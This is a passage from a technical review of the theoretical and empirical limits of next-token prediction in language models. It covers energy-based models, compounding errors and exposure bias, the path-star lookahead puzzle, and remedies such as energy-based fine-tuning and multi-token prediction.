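A model "singles out" a set of texts if it gives a positive probability to every text in the set and to no others. A set is in P if a program can determine in polynomial time whether a text belongs to it.

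An energy-based model can score the SAT texts easily because it only has to score complete texts. It checks whether the assignment satisfies the formula and gives a score of zero if it doesn't. But it has no quick way to write such a text, since it would first have to find a satisfying assignment. A lookup table predicts quickly because it stores the correct next-token probabilities for every possible prefix, but it grows exponentially with the length of the text.

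In practice, the extra expressive power of energy-based models has been hard to use. In pilot experiments, Lin and colleagues trained them with an objective that avoids the normalizer, and they predicted held-out text worse than comparable left-to-right models. A hybrid did better. It multiplies the probability p₀(x) from a trained left-to-right model by a learned correction for the whole text:

P(x) ∝ p₀(x) × exp(g(x))

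The hybrid predicted text slightly but significantly better than the left-to-right model alone on all three datasets tested, with two types of network. The gain shows that whole-text scores captured something the left-to-right models had missed. It does not show that those models could not represent it, because they may just not have learned it.

### The right score already contains the future

A left-to-right model can look ahead even though it scores one token at a time. *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) shows that, with unlimited computation, every energy-based model has an exact left-to-right equivalent, and vice versa.

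Suppose that an energy-based model scores a text by adding up a score r(s, y) for each token y after each prefix s. (A model with only one score for the whole text can assign it to the last token.) The probability that y comes next is then the total weight of all texts that start with s and y, divided by the total weight of all texts that start with s. The weight of a text is the exponential of its score. The scores inside s appear in both totals and cancel out, which leaves

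P(y | s) ∝ exp(r(s, y)) × (sum of exp(remaining score) over all continuations of s followed by y)

Let V(s followed by y) be the logarithm of that sum, where V stands for value and no longer for the size of the vocabulary. Taking logarithms gives the score that a left-to-right model needs for the next token:

q(s, y) = r(s, y) + V(s followed by y)

If y is the end token, q equals r because nothing follows. Otherwise, q also includes V, the value of everything that could come after y. Each V is the logarithm of the sum of exp(q) over the possible next tokens, calculated backwards from the end of the text.

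The miniature language from the start of the report shows the effect. Suppose both first words have a score of r = 0, and the second word's score is the logarithm of the phrase's probability, which is log 0.3 for "hot tea" and "hot soup" and log 0.4 for "cold tea". Then V is log(0.3 + 0.3) = log 0.6 after "hot" and log 0.4 after "cold", so the correct first-word probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. Since r is the same for both first words, this difference comes entirely from words that the model has not yet written.

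This matters for post-training. When developers reward a model for good answers while penalizing it for drifting from its earlier behavior, the ideal result is itself an energy-based model:

P(answer | prompt) ∝ P_old(answer | prompt) × exp(reward)

Suppose a reward of log 3 for "soup" triples the weight of "hot soup", from 0.3 to 0.9. The weights then add up to 1.6, of which 1.2 belongs to phrases starting with "hot". The probability of "hot" should therefore rise from 0.6 to 0.75, even though the reward is for the second word. Blondel and colleagues describe this kind of training as distilling an energy-based model into a left-to-right one.

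The mapping also helps justify training by next-token prediction. Blondel and colleagues prove that both types of model have the same lowest achievable loss if their functions can take any form. A left-to-right model that reached this minimum through teacher forcing would learn the V terms without anyone computing them explicitly. In tests on tiny artificial languages, where the researchers could calculate the normalizer exactly, both types of model converged to the same loss.

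This does not contradict Lin and colleagues, because converting energy-based scores to left-to-right ones takes far more computation than the reverse. It requires a sum over all possible continuations, whose number grows exponentially with their length, while the reverse requires only one sum over the vocabulary per token. For the SAT texts, computing V after a formula amounts to counting its solutions. A network can only approximate such values, and the errors matter more in longer texts. If every score q is within δ of the correct one, the KL divergence between the two models is at most 2Tδ for texts of up to T tokens.

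Blondel and colleagues acknowledge that a left-to-right model has to estimate the value of every possible continuation from the prefix alone, while an energy-based model only has to score the finished text, which it can process in both directions. They do not compare how hard the two functions are to learn.

### What minimizing the loss can guarantee

Cao and Vempala's factoring example shows that left-to-right models cannot match every distribution, but these models may still come close enough that no simple test could detect the difference.

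Cao and Vempala's tests take a prefix from a real document and the k tokens that follow it, and output 0 or 1. A test might output 1 whenever those k tokens contain an arithmetic mistake. The advantage of a test is the difference between how often it outputs 1 for the model's continuations and for the real ones. Cao and Vempala prove that if training minimizes the next-token loss, then with probability at least 0.9, trying only two model sizes is enough to find a model against which no test of limited size and running time has an advantage above ε. The network's size is polynomial in k, 1/ε and the size of the tests, and does not depend on the length of the documents.

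The proof turns any successful test into an improvement of the model. Suppose that a test d has advantage α. Split the text into blocks of k tokens and change the probability of each block to

q′(block | prefix) ∝ q(block | prefix) × exp(−α × d)

Cao and Vempala show that making the blocks that the test flags less likely cuts the average loss per token by at least α²/4k, and that a slightly larger network can make this correction. So the developer trains one model, then a slightly larger one. If the loss falls by less than ε²/4k, no test in the class can have an advantage above ε, because the larger size would otherwise have allowed a better model. The developer doesn't need to know what the tests are to draw this conclusion. For k = 10 and ε = 0.1, the threshold is a drop of 0.00025 per token, measured with natural logarithms.

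This is a strong result for an objective that concerns only one token at a time. It means that a remaining flaw that a small test can detect within k tokens leaves room for a measurable improvement in next-token loss. But the guarantee comes with a large bill. To apply the correction one token at a time, the network has to normalize over all possible blocks of k tokens, which is a shorter version of the sum behind V. If the tests run for time τ, the bound on the model's running time is

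τ × (k2ᵏ)^O(k/ε²)

With k = 10 and ε = 0.1, the factor is about 10⁴⁰¹⁰ even if the constant hidden in the O is 1. The theorem therefore cannot explain why practical models write coherently. Cao and Vempala think an increase of this kind is unavoidable for some distributions, including their own factoring example, because a small test can check the answer by multiplying the proposed factors.

The theorem applies to recurrent networks, not to transformers. It assumes that training finds the lowest possible loss for a model of a given size, which gradient descent may not do, and it does not establish how much training text is enough. Because the tests start from real prefixes, the guarantee does not directly cover what happens after a model's own output has diverged from real text.

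### Chain of thought as hidden text

A left-to-right model can escape some of these limits without changing its order, by writing intermediate working before its answer. If the reader sees only the answer, the working z is hidden text, and the probability of the answer becomes a sum over everything the model might have written first:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(z | prompt) × P(answer | prompt, z), summed over all possible workings z

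Each term is a product of ordinary next-token probabilities and takes little compute, but the number of terms grows exponentially with the length of the working. The model doesn't have to add them up to generate an answer. It samples one working and then continues with an answer, which is therefore drawn with the right probability. This is the third row of the table, where sampling stays efficient but scoring does not. Lin and colleagues identified this solution in 2021 and gave the example of early "self-talk" methods, in which a model generates an analysis of the text so far before continuing it.

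Hidden text solves the factoring problem. The model first writes "83, 97" where the reader cannot see it, then multiplies the two numbers and writes "The prime factors of 8051 are 83 × 97". The same method works for SAT if the model first chooses an assignment and then writes a formula that the assignment satisfies. In both cases, the hidden text must come before the text that depends on it. Lin and colleagues point out that hidden text at the end of a document adds no expressive power.

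That condition limits what chain of thought can do for a user. If the user supplies the number 8051, the model can no longer choose the primes first and has to find them in its working. A polynomial number of tokens, each computed in polynomial time, is still a polynomial amount of computation. If working of that length reliably solved SAT, SAT would be in P/poly. Longer working can solve SAT by trying every assignment, but a formula with 100 variables could require about 10³⁰ attempts.

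The practical benefit is greater for problems that are efficiently solvable but take more steps than a network can perform before its next token. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations it can do in sequence for a single prediction. Each token of written working gives it another pass through those layers, and it can read back its earlier results. To multiply 83 by 97, it can write 83 × 7 = 581, then 83 × 90 = 7470, and then add them to get 8051, so that each step needs only a short calculation.

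Eran Malach extended this idea in a 2023 paper. As Cao and Vempala summarize the result, next-token predictors can approximate any function that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, computes efficiently. A Turing machine changes only a small part of its memory at each step, so if a model writes out the steps, each prediction can be simple. But the model has to learn which steps to write, and ordinary text often gives the answer without them.

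## Do small errors build up over a long output?

Suppose a model's next-token probabilities are nearly right. Rare mistakes could still ruin a long answer, because the model reads each token it writes before choosing the next. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, turned this worry into the best-known argument against left-to-right models. In a lecture, LeCun (2025), in *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI*, drew a tree of all possible token sequences, with a smaller tree of correct answers inside it. If each token has a probability e of leaving the smaller tree, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

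P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.01 and n = 200, the answer has a 13% chance of being correct. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, expresses the decline as a half-life of roughly (ln 2)/e tokens, or about 70 tokens when e is 1% and 700 when it is 0.1%. Better training lengthens the half-life, but the probability still falls toward zero as the answer gets longer. LeCun concluded that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

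### What the formula assumes

By the chain rule, the exact probability of a correct answer is (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)…(1 − eₙ), where eᵢ is the chance that token i leaves the tree of correct answers when all the tokens before it have stayed inside. LeCun's version also requires e to be the same at every token. In practice, the risk varies a great deal. For example, once a model has written "ech" and "id", it is unlikely to get the "na" of "echidna" wrong.

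The 2025 slide adds the condition that errors are independent, which *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024) had left out. LeCun called this a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, according to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025). The assumption matters because mistakes may cluster. If 1% of tokens are wrong but the wrong ones come in bursts of ten, a 200-token answer contains 0.2 bursts on average and has about an 82% chance of containing none.

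The argument also depends on how many answers are correct. Bachmann and Nagarajan formalize it for the case where only one response is correct, so any departure from that response is an error. This suits a multiplication problem but not an essay. LeCun's tree allows for many correct answers, but then e should count only the tokens after which no correct answer is possible. An odd word choice rarely rules out a correct answer, and neither does an arithmetic slip if the model can correct it later and the reader needs only the result.

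Suppose the model repairs 95% of its errors. The rate of unrepaired errors drops from 0.01 to 0.0005 per token, and the chance of at least one in 200 tokens drops from 87% to about 10%. But the chance of having no unrepaired errors still falls exponentially with length, and is below 1% for an answer of 10,000 tokens.

The long-run result changes if the model can repair an error at any later point and only the final state counts. Miranda proposes modeling this as a chain with two states, on track and off track. If the text leaves the track with probability e per token and returns with probability r, the probability of being on track after n tokens is

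r/(e + r) + [e/(e + r)] × (1 − e − r)ⁿ

For e = 0.01 and r = 0.1, the first term is 0.91 and the second is negligible by 200 tokens. The text therefore has a 91% chance of being on track after either 200 or 20,000 tokens. Miranda suggests testing which curve better fits models that work with a checker, such as the proof checker Lean, but gives no results. The answer probably depends on the task, because a model can go back and fix a step in a proof, but an agent can't undo an action such as sending an email.

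### What LeCun says now

LeCun's case against language models has since moved away from the formula. In *World Models*, his slides for an April 2026 lecture, LeCun (2026) neither repeated nor retracted it, and wrote that generative prediction "works great for text and other discrete symbol sequences". He objected instead that agents built on language models choose actions without predicting the consequences. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that he still sees the approach as essentially a dead end.

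In Seoul that October, LeCun acknowledged that AI can prove theorems but argued that it does not reliably understand cause and effect in the physical world (Jo, 2026, *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI's shift to physical world*). The 2025 slides had also included the claim that left-to-right models "cannot be made factual, non-toxic, etc." At the Seoul event, LeCun said that developers can fine-tune language models to avoid dangerous answers (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*).

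Errors can also compound in LeCun's proposed alternative. It relies on a world model, which predicts how a situation will change after each imagined action. To plan several steps ahead, the program uses each prediction as the input for the next. To address this, LeCun proposes adding higher levels that predict further ahead in less detail.

### The older version from imitation learning

Researchers in imitation learning, which trains programs to copy an expert's actions, made a more careful version of this argument much earlier. A program that learns to drive from recordings of a good driver gets few examples of how to return to the middle of the road, because a good driver rarely strays from it.

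Suppose a task has T steps, and at each step the program makes a mistake with probability at most ε, as long as it is in a situation the expert would have reached. After its first mistake, it may be somewhere unfamiliar, and in the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong. A first mistake at step 1 then costs T mistakes, one at step 2 costs T − 1, and so on. The expected number is at most

ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε × T(T + 1)/2

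With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, this is about 5 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if mistakes had no aftereffects. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a bound of this kind, which grows with the square of the task's length. Unlike LeCun's formula, it allows the error rate to rise after a mistake. But it is an upper limit, and a program that can recover from mistakes can make far fewer. Ross and Bagnell proposed training the program over several rounds of interaction, so that it also learns from the situations its own actions lead to.

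In language modeling, the similar mismatch between teacher forcing and sampling is called exposure bias. In 2015 Samy Bengio and colleagues at Google proposed scheduled sampling as a remedy. This method replaces some of the true earlier tokens with tokens sampled from the model, and does so more often as training goes on.

The target is still the next token of the original text, which may not fit the replacement. In the earlier miniature language, "cold soup" never occurs. But if the training text is "hot soup" and the program replaces "hot" with "cold", the model learns to continue "cold" with "soup". If the program always replaced the first word, the model would learn to pick the second word without regard to the first. It would then write "cold soup" 12% of the time (0.4 × 0.3).

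Researchers have also disagreed about how serious exposure bias is. *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning* (Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Braverman and colleagues (2019) measured the entropy of each successive token a model generated and found that it rose steadily. The entropy would have stayed level if the generated text were statistically just like real text. Tianxing He and colleagues, in *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2021), had models continue both human-written openings and openings the models had generated. If exposure bias were severe, the human openings should have led to much better text. The difference was small and did not seem to grow with length, and the models showed some ability to recover from poor openings. These findings are compatible, since a model can become less certain as it writes without its next few sentences getting much worse.

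### When no available model fits the text

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, explain when training itself makes errors grow with length. They measure the gap between the true distribution P and the model's distribution Q with the squared Hellinger distance:

D² = Σ (√P(x) − √Q(x))², summed over all texts x

If we grade texts on any scale from 0 to 1, the model's texts score at most D lower on average than real ones.

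First suppose that one of the M models the developer could choose from matches the true distribution exactly. An earlier theorem, which Rohatgi and colleagues build on, then guarantees that next-token training on n texts finds a model with

D² ≤ 2 log(M/δ) / n

with probability at least 1 − δ. The length of the texts does not appear. With a million candidate models, 10,000 texts and δ = 0.05, the average grade falls by at most 0.06, whether the texts have ten tokens or ten thousand. Longer texts offer more chances to go wrong, but they also give the model more to learn from, which lowers the error per token. LeCun's formula misses this effect because it holds e fixed.

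The guarantee does not hold under misspecification, when none of the available models matches the true distribution. Rohatgi and colleagues show that if the best available model has a squared distance of ε², next-token training can pick one whose squared distance is on the order of ε² × H, where H is the number of tokens in each text.

In an invented example, two models are compared on texts of 1,000 tokens. Model A is perfect except on one text in 10,000, where its probability for every token is too low by a factor of 2.718. This adds 1 to the loss per token, measured in natural logarithms, or 1,000 for that text, which averages to 0.1 per text over all texts. Model B makes tiny errors everywhere, for an average extra loss of 0.09 per text, so it has the lower next-token training loss. But B's squared distance is about 0.045, hundreds of times greater than A's, and its texts would be noticeably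 worse.

Changing the loss for individual tokens cannot remove the problem. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that for any objective that adds up a separate loss for each token, the ratio of the chosen model's squared distance to the best model's can grow at least in proportion to length. The ρ-estimator, a statistical method, keeps this ratio constant, so the training data contain enough information to avoid the growth, but the method requires an impractical kind of optimization. Under a standard assumption from cryptography, no efficient algorithm can do substantially better than proportional growth, even for a simple class of models.

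Current models are almost certainly misspecified, since no network matches the distribution of human text exactly. But the theorem covers only the worst cases, so we can't use it to estimate how much ordinary text is affected.

### When a model reads its own mistakes

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) measured how errors build up in practice, using a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. Each model received a dictionary that matched five-letter words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

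They first tested open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without writing out intermediate steps. All but the smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have kept that chance above 50% for 68 turns. The models' accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on, which contradicts the assumption of a constant e.

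Either the longer context or the mistakes in it could have caused this. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of the model's earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct record, accuracy was somewhat lower than at the start, so length did some harm. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning.

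Even models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3, got worse when the record of earlier answers contained errors, though they stayed almost perfect for 100 turns when it was correct. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this is the downside of learning from examples in the prompt. A model trained to continue text plausibly will continue a record full of errors with another error.

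Earlier errors did not reduce the accuracy of reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before each answer. The accuracy of the Qwen3 models in thinking mode held steady at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Prompting ordinary models to write out their working or check their answers did not have this effect. The reasoning models had gone through reinforcement learning, which rewards success instead of plausible continuation. They also worked out each turn without referring to their previous answers. Sinha and colleagues did not determine which of these differences mattered more, but deleting the earlier turns also helped ordinary models.

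### How long a task can models complete?

The arithmetic of compounding errors also has an encouraging side. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the task, it has a 50% chance of completing about

H = ln 0.5 / ln p

steps. Raising p from 99% to 99.5% doubles H from 69 steps to 138, and 99.9% gives 693. Gains that look small on a test of single steps can therefore multiply the length of the tasks a model can finish.

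Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a reasoning model could look up and add in a single answer while getting the total right at least 80% of the time. The last column below shows the per-step error rate this implies if every step is equally likely to go wrong and the model corrects no mistakes.

| Model (2025) | Steps | Implied errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 steps |
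| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 steps |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 steps |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 steps |

Without written working, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 could not manage more than six steps. Adding numbers is much simpler than real work, where agents choose among many actions and can often undo a mistake. But Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in more realistic tests of agents, including one on online shopping.

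For longer work, they cite measurements by METR, an organization that tests what AI systems can do. METR defines a task's length as the time a skilled person takes to complete it. In 2025 it found that the length of software tasks that leading models complete with a 50% success rate was doubling every seven months. By late 2026, agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

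This is hard to reconcile with LeCun's formula unless e is tiny. By that formula, a 50% success rate on a task requiring 100,000 tokens would mean that only about one token in 144,000 causes a fatal error. It seems more likely that agents make many mistakes and fix most of them, for example by running their code and reading the error messages.

### Training on the model's own output

Developers can teach a model to recover from mistakes by training it on text it has generated. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes complete answers and a program checks them, for instance by running tests on code or comparing a number with the known solution. Training then makes the tokens of successful answers more likely. Some of those answers contain a mistake that the model later corrected, so it also learns to make such corrections. Ranzato and colleagues had already proposed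 reinforcement learning as a remedy for exposure bias in 2015.

However, the method needs answers that a program can check, and its reward is a single number for the whole answer. Jelassi and colleagues found that the method also made models considerably worse at predicting real text. In March 2026 they introduced an alternative called energy-based fine-tuning, which compares generated text with real text and needs no checker.

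A frozen copy of the original model turns each text into a list of numbers, called features, taken from the network's internal activity. If φ stands for these features, the new loss is

L = average over prompts of ‖ mean φ(model's continuations) − mean φ(real continuations) ‖²

For each prompt, the model generates n short continuations of only eight tokens each. Continuation j then receives the reward

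2 φⱼ · φ_real − [2/(n − 1)] × Σ φⱼ · φₖ, summed over the other continuations k

The first term rewards similarity to the real text, and the second penalizes similarity to the model's other attempts. For example, suppose "tea" and "soup" follow the prompt "hot" equally often, and their features are (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the model writes "tea" three times and "soup" once, each "tea" gets an average reward of 1 − 4/3 = −1/3 over the two possible real continuations, while "soup" gets 1, so training makes "soup" more likely. If the model instead writes each word twice, both get 1/3, and training favors neither word.

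In *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, Jelassi and colleagues tested energy-based fine-tuning on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, combining the new loss with the ordinary next-token loss. They compared it with supervised fine-tuning, which uses the next-token loss alone, and with reinforcement learning. On programming questions and translation, energy-based fine-tuning matched or beat reinforcement learning and outperformed supervised fine-tuning. It also predicted held-out text better than both. On raw Python files, which have no tests to provide a reward, it again beat supervised fine-tuning.

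In the experiments, the gap between the features of generated and real text widened with the length of the continuation after supervised fine-tuning. Energy-based fine-tuning left the smallest gap at every length tested, even though it trained on only eight generated tokens at a time. Reinforcement learning left a larger gap than the original model had. Energy-based fine-tuning is trained to reduce this gap, so its advantage on that measure is unsurprising, but its programming and translation scores are independent evidence. The largest model tested was far smaller than today's leading systems.

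## Can next-token training fail to teach lookahead?

Bachmann and Nagarajan devised a puzzle to show that teacher forcing can fail to produce an accurate next-token predictor. The puzzle requires lookahead, which means working out something about a later token before choosing an earlier one. Models trained with teacher forcing pick the first step at random, then continue almost perfectly from that step, whether or not it was right.

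### A puzzle with one hard choice

The path-star task uses a graph in which several arms leave a start node. Here is a small one with three arms:

```
      ┌──> 12 ──> 8  ──> 31
5 ────┼──> 40 ──> 3  ──> 22  (goal)
      └──> 17 ──> 26 ──> 9
```

The model doesn't receive the drawing. It receives the edges in random order, then the start and the goal:

3→22, 5→17, 8→31, 40→3, 26→9, 5→12, 17→26, 5→40, 12→8; start 5, goal 22

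The model must write 5, 40, 3, 22, the arm that ends at the goal. Only the step from 5 requires a choice, because every other node has at most one outward edge. The simplest way to choose is to work backwards from the goal. The edge into 22 comes from 3, and the edge into 3 comes from 40, so the step from 5 must go to 40.

Teacher forcing makes most of the answer even easier to predict, because the model receives the true path up to each position:

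| Path so far | Next node | Easiest way to find it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | trace the arm back from 22 |
| 5, 40 | 3 | look up the edge that starts at 40 |
| 5, 40, 3 | 22 | look up the edge that starts at 3, or copy the goal |

Bachmann and Nagarajan call this lookup the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintended cues. Once the model has learned it, the later nodes add almost nothing to the loss, leaving the first node as the only one that rewards tracing an arm backwards.

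A model that uses the shortcut and guesses the first node has a loss of log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, for the whole answer, while a model that traced the arm would have a loss of zero. So a left-to-right model can represent the solution, and maximum likelihood favors it, but it is difficult to reach by gradient descent.

### What the experiments found

For each shape of graph, Bachmann and Nagarajan trained models on 200,000 examples and tested them on new graphs of the same shape, with nodes numbered at random from a set of 100. They used a small transformer and a Mamba model, both trained from scratch, and GPT-2 Large, which already had ordinary pretraining. Training generally continued until the model got every training example right. These are the results for GPT-2 Large, in percent:

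| Arms | Nodes in path | Random guess | Standard training | Shortcut test | Path reversed | Path hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 50 | 48.9 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 | 20 | 50 | 49.2 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 19.4 | 100 | 99.6 | 99.0 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 10.3 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 97.8 |
| 20 | 5 | 5 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 0.0 |

With standard training, the model did no better than picking an arm at random. The two models trained from scratch did no better, so GPT-2's pretraining does not explain the failure. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) reports the same chance-level results in a rerun.

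To test for the shortcut, the researchers supplied a randomly chosen neighbor of the start as the first step. The model followed that arm to its end almost every time, even when it led away from the goal. The exception was the graph with 20 arms, where the models struggled to fit even the training examples. When given the correct first node, the small transformer stayed accurate on paths of up to 40 nodes, so errors did not build up along the way.

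Reversing the path solved the puzzle. When the model starts from the goal, it can find each step with a single lookup and needs no lookahead. (Writing the digits of a sum in reverse order helps models learn addition for a similar reason.) The network, the loss and the number of examples stayed the same, so the trouble lies in combining the start-to-goal order with teacher forcing. However, with 20 arms, both models trained from scratch scored zero even on reversed paths.

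The last column shows results for teacherless training, which replaces every earlier node of the true path with a dummy token. The model has to predict the whole path from the graph alone, so it can't use the shortcut. GPT-2 Large solved several of the graphs this way. On the five-arm graph, it learned the nodes nearest the goal first, as one would expect if it was working backwards. But this objective is hard to train on. Mamba failed on every graph, and the small transformer solved only the easiest one.

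Other methods that do not generate tokens in a fixed order can avoid the failure. In *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026), diffusion models found the path almost every time on graphs with five arms, while a left-to-right model's success rate stayed at one in five.

### Why a single hard token is so hard

The first node is hard to learn by itself. When Bachmann and Nagarajan removed the rest of the path and trained GPT-2 Large to predict only the first node, it still scored no better than chance. So the shortcut hurts training by removing the help that the other nodes could have given, not by leaving the model in a state from which it can't learn the first node.

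They explain this by counting the possible combinations of operations. If tracing the arm takes four steps and the network could use any of ten simple operations at each, there are 10⁴ combinations. For paths that need 19 steps, there are 10¹⁹. One wrong operation makes the trace end up somewhere else in the graph, so a nearly correct combination predicts no better than a completely wrong one, and gradient descent has no partial success to build on.

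If two of the puzzle's arms are drawn as parallel tracks, then between one step and the next the arms either stay on their tracks or swap. To tell which track the goal's arm started on, the model has to know whether the number of swaps is odd or even, and missing a single swap reverses the answer. Gradient descent is notoriously bad at learning this odd-or-even function, called parity. *The Belief State Transformer* (Hu, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) proves that once a model has perfected the shortcut, learning the right path is at least as hard as learning parity.

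### Too much supervision

The sharpest dissent comes from Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, who shows that ordinary decoder-only models can learn the puzzle after fairly small changes to the training. Frydenlund put the question before the graph, generated new graphs throughout training and used no more node labels than each graph needed. The models still failed. They succeeded on small graphs after any one of several further changes:

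- hiding or replacing some of the true earlier nodes, much as in scheduled sampling
- naming a random node on the arm as the goal, and not always its end
- mixing arms of different lengths
- training on branching trees, then testing on the original puzzle
- training the model to rank all the remaining nodes of the arm above the others.

Some of these changes work while leaving the shortcut fully available, so blocking it is not necessary. Frydenlund argues that they all work by breaking the hard step into easier versions of itself. In the example above, if the goal is 3, the model needs only one step back to find 40. Once it can do that, finding 40 from 22 takes one more step of the same kind. The original puzzle always requires the full distance, and its true path reveals everything else. Frydenlund calls this supervision "adulterated" because the extra information interferes with learning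 the hard step.

Hu and colleagues had also tried naming intermediate nodes as goals, without success. Frydenlund repeated the test with the original puzzle's settings, including its fixed training set, and only 3 of 20 runs learned the task. Part of the difficulty therefore comes from details unrelated to looking ahead. Listing each arm's edges in order also made the puzzle learnable, even when they were mixed with the edges of other arms. With a causal mask, an edge's representation can't use edges listed after it, so a random order is harder to process.

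Another experiment raises doubts about whether the puzzle tests planning. Frydenlund had models first write down each arm's first and last nodes as a pair, which requires following each arm from end to end but not choosing between them. The models learned to list and sort the nodes but could not match them up, and only 4 of 80 runs solved the puzzle. The hard part seems to be reconstructing an arm, since choosing one is easy once the arms are known.

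These results refute the broad claim that next-token training cannot teach this task, but the task remains hard. Frydenlund tested graphs with at most five arms and paths of at most 15 nodes, and every method failed as the graphs grew. The simplest solution is to write the arm's nodes backwards before answering. Models did not learn to do this on their own when Frydenlund let them write the nodes in any order, although they learned it at once when trained on reversed paths.

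### Does the failure reach ordinary text?

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that stories pose the same problem. In their example, Bob turns against his friend Alex, and readers learn later that Bob is a double agent who failed on purpose. A writer has to plan this explanation before writing the betrayal. During training, however, the model receives the betrayal and the clues before it predicts the explanation, so the explanation is fairly easy to predict. The model may then learn to produce arbitrary twists and explain them afterwards. Bachmann and Nagarajan did not test this conjecture, and they acknowledge that it is unclear whether the failure extends to ordinary text.

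Frydenlund's results give a reason to expect less trouble with ordinary text, which contains many easier versions of the same problem. For example, some explanations come a hundred pages after the event, but others come in the next sentence. The path-star task excludes this variety by design. This argument is plausible, but nobody knows how much of the necessary variety a training collection contains.

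*Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses tasks that are somewhat closer to real writing because they have many correct answers. One is modeled on jokes such as "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The punchline comes last, but the writer needs it first to choose "shoes" and "spies". In the artificial version, a hidden graph connects parents to children, and the model must write two children followed by the parent they share.

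Teacher forcing makes the parent easy to predict, because the two children are already in the input. The model then has to learn pair by pair which children can appear together, without first choosing a parent. With 100 parents and 50 children each, there are 5,000 links between parents and children but about 250,000 ordered pairs of siblings. Next-token training can still learn the task, but it needs far more data.

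In the other three tasks, the model writes triangles from a hidden graph, scrambled lists of edges that form a ring, or scrambled lists of edges that form a line. No token order makes these easy, so writing the answer backwards doesn't help. Nagarajan and colleagues scored models by the share of their outputs that were valid, different from one another and absent from the training data. Adding a teacherless loss when fine-tuning Gemma, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, raised the score nearly fivefold on the sibling and triangle tasks. The model also copied its training examples less. Nagarajan and colleagues expect the gap to shrink with more training data.

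The effect was small on real text. When GPT-2 models were fine-tuned to summarize news articles, teacherless training made the larger models' summaries slightly more varied at the same level of quality on one dataset, but the difference was not always noticeable on the other. Teacherless training did consistently improve the quality of the summaries.

Models that write a chain of thought can also avoid the hard prediction by tracing the path backwards before they answer. This may not be enough for larger problems. According to *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025), reasoning models get worse at naming the next node on a shortest path as the task requires more lookahead. This decline could have many causes besides next-token training, such as the amount of searching required.

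### Predicting several tokens from one prefix

The most widely used remedy is multi-token prediction. At each position, the model predicts the next n tokens from the same prefix, and the loss adds up all the predictions:

L(θ) = − Σₜ Σᵢ log P_θ,ᵢ(xₜ₊ᵢ | x₁, …, xₜ), for i = 1 to n

Multi-token prediction trains a model to predict the next n tokens at each position, so n = 1 gives the ordinary next-token loss. *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues, 2024) shares most of the network across the n predictions and gives each one its own output part, called a head. During generation, the program can discard every head except the first and sample one token at a time as usual.

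The small graph shows why this should help. After "5", the first head has to predict 40, the second 3 and the third 22. The second head has not received 40, so it can't look up the edge from 40 and has to go one step back from the goal. Training it pushes the shared network to find 3, from which the first head needs only one more step back to reach 40. The extra heads supply the easier versions of the problem that Frydenlund considers essential.

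Gloeckle and colleagues trained models with 300 million to 13 billion parameters on computer code, keeping total parameters equal in each comparison. At 13 billion parameters, models trained with multi-token prediction solved 12% more problems on one programming test and 17% more on another than models trained with next-token prediction. The smallest models did worse with multi-token prediction. At 7 billion parameters, training to predict four tokens at once raised the success rate on basic Python problems from 30.0% to 33.8%. After longer training, on a trillion tokens in four passes over the data, the gain was smaller, from 40.7% to 43.1%, and there was no gain on a second programming test.

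Results on ordinary language were mixed. On multiple-choice tests, models trained to predict two tokens at once matched next-token models, and models trained to predict four did slightly worse. Multi-token prediction improved summaries, but the improvement shrank with more training data. On school mathematics, two-token models did better than next-token models after 200 billion training tokens but worse after 500 billion.

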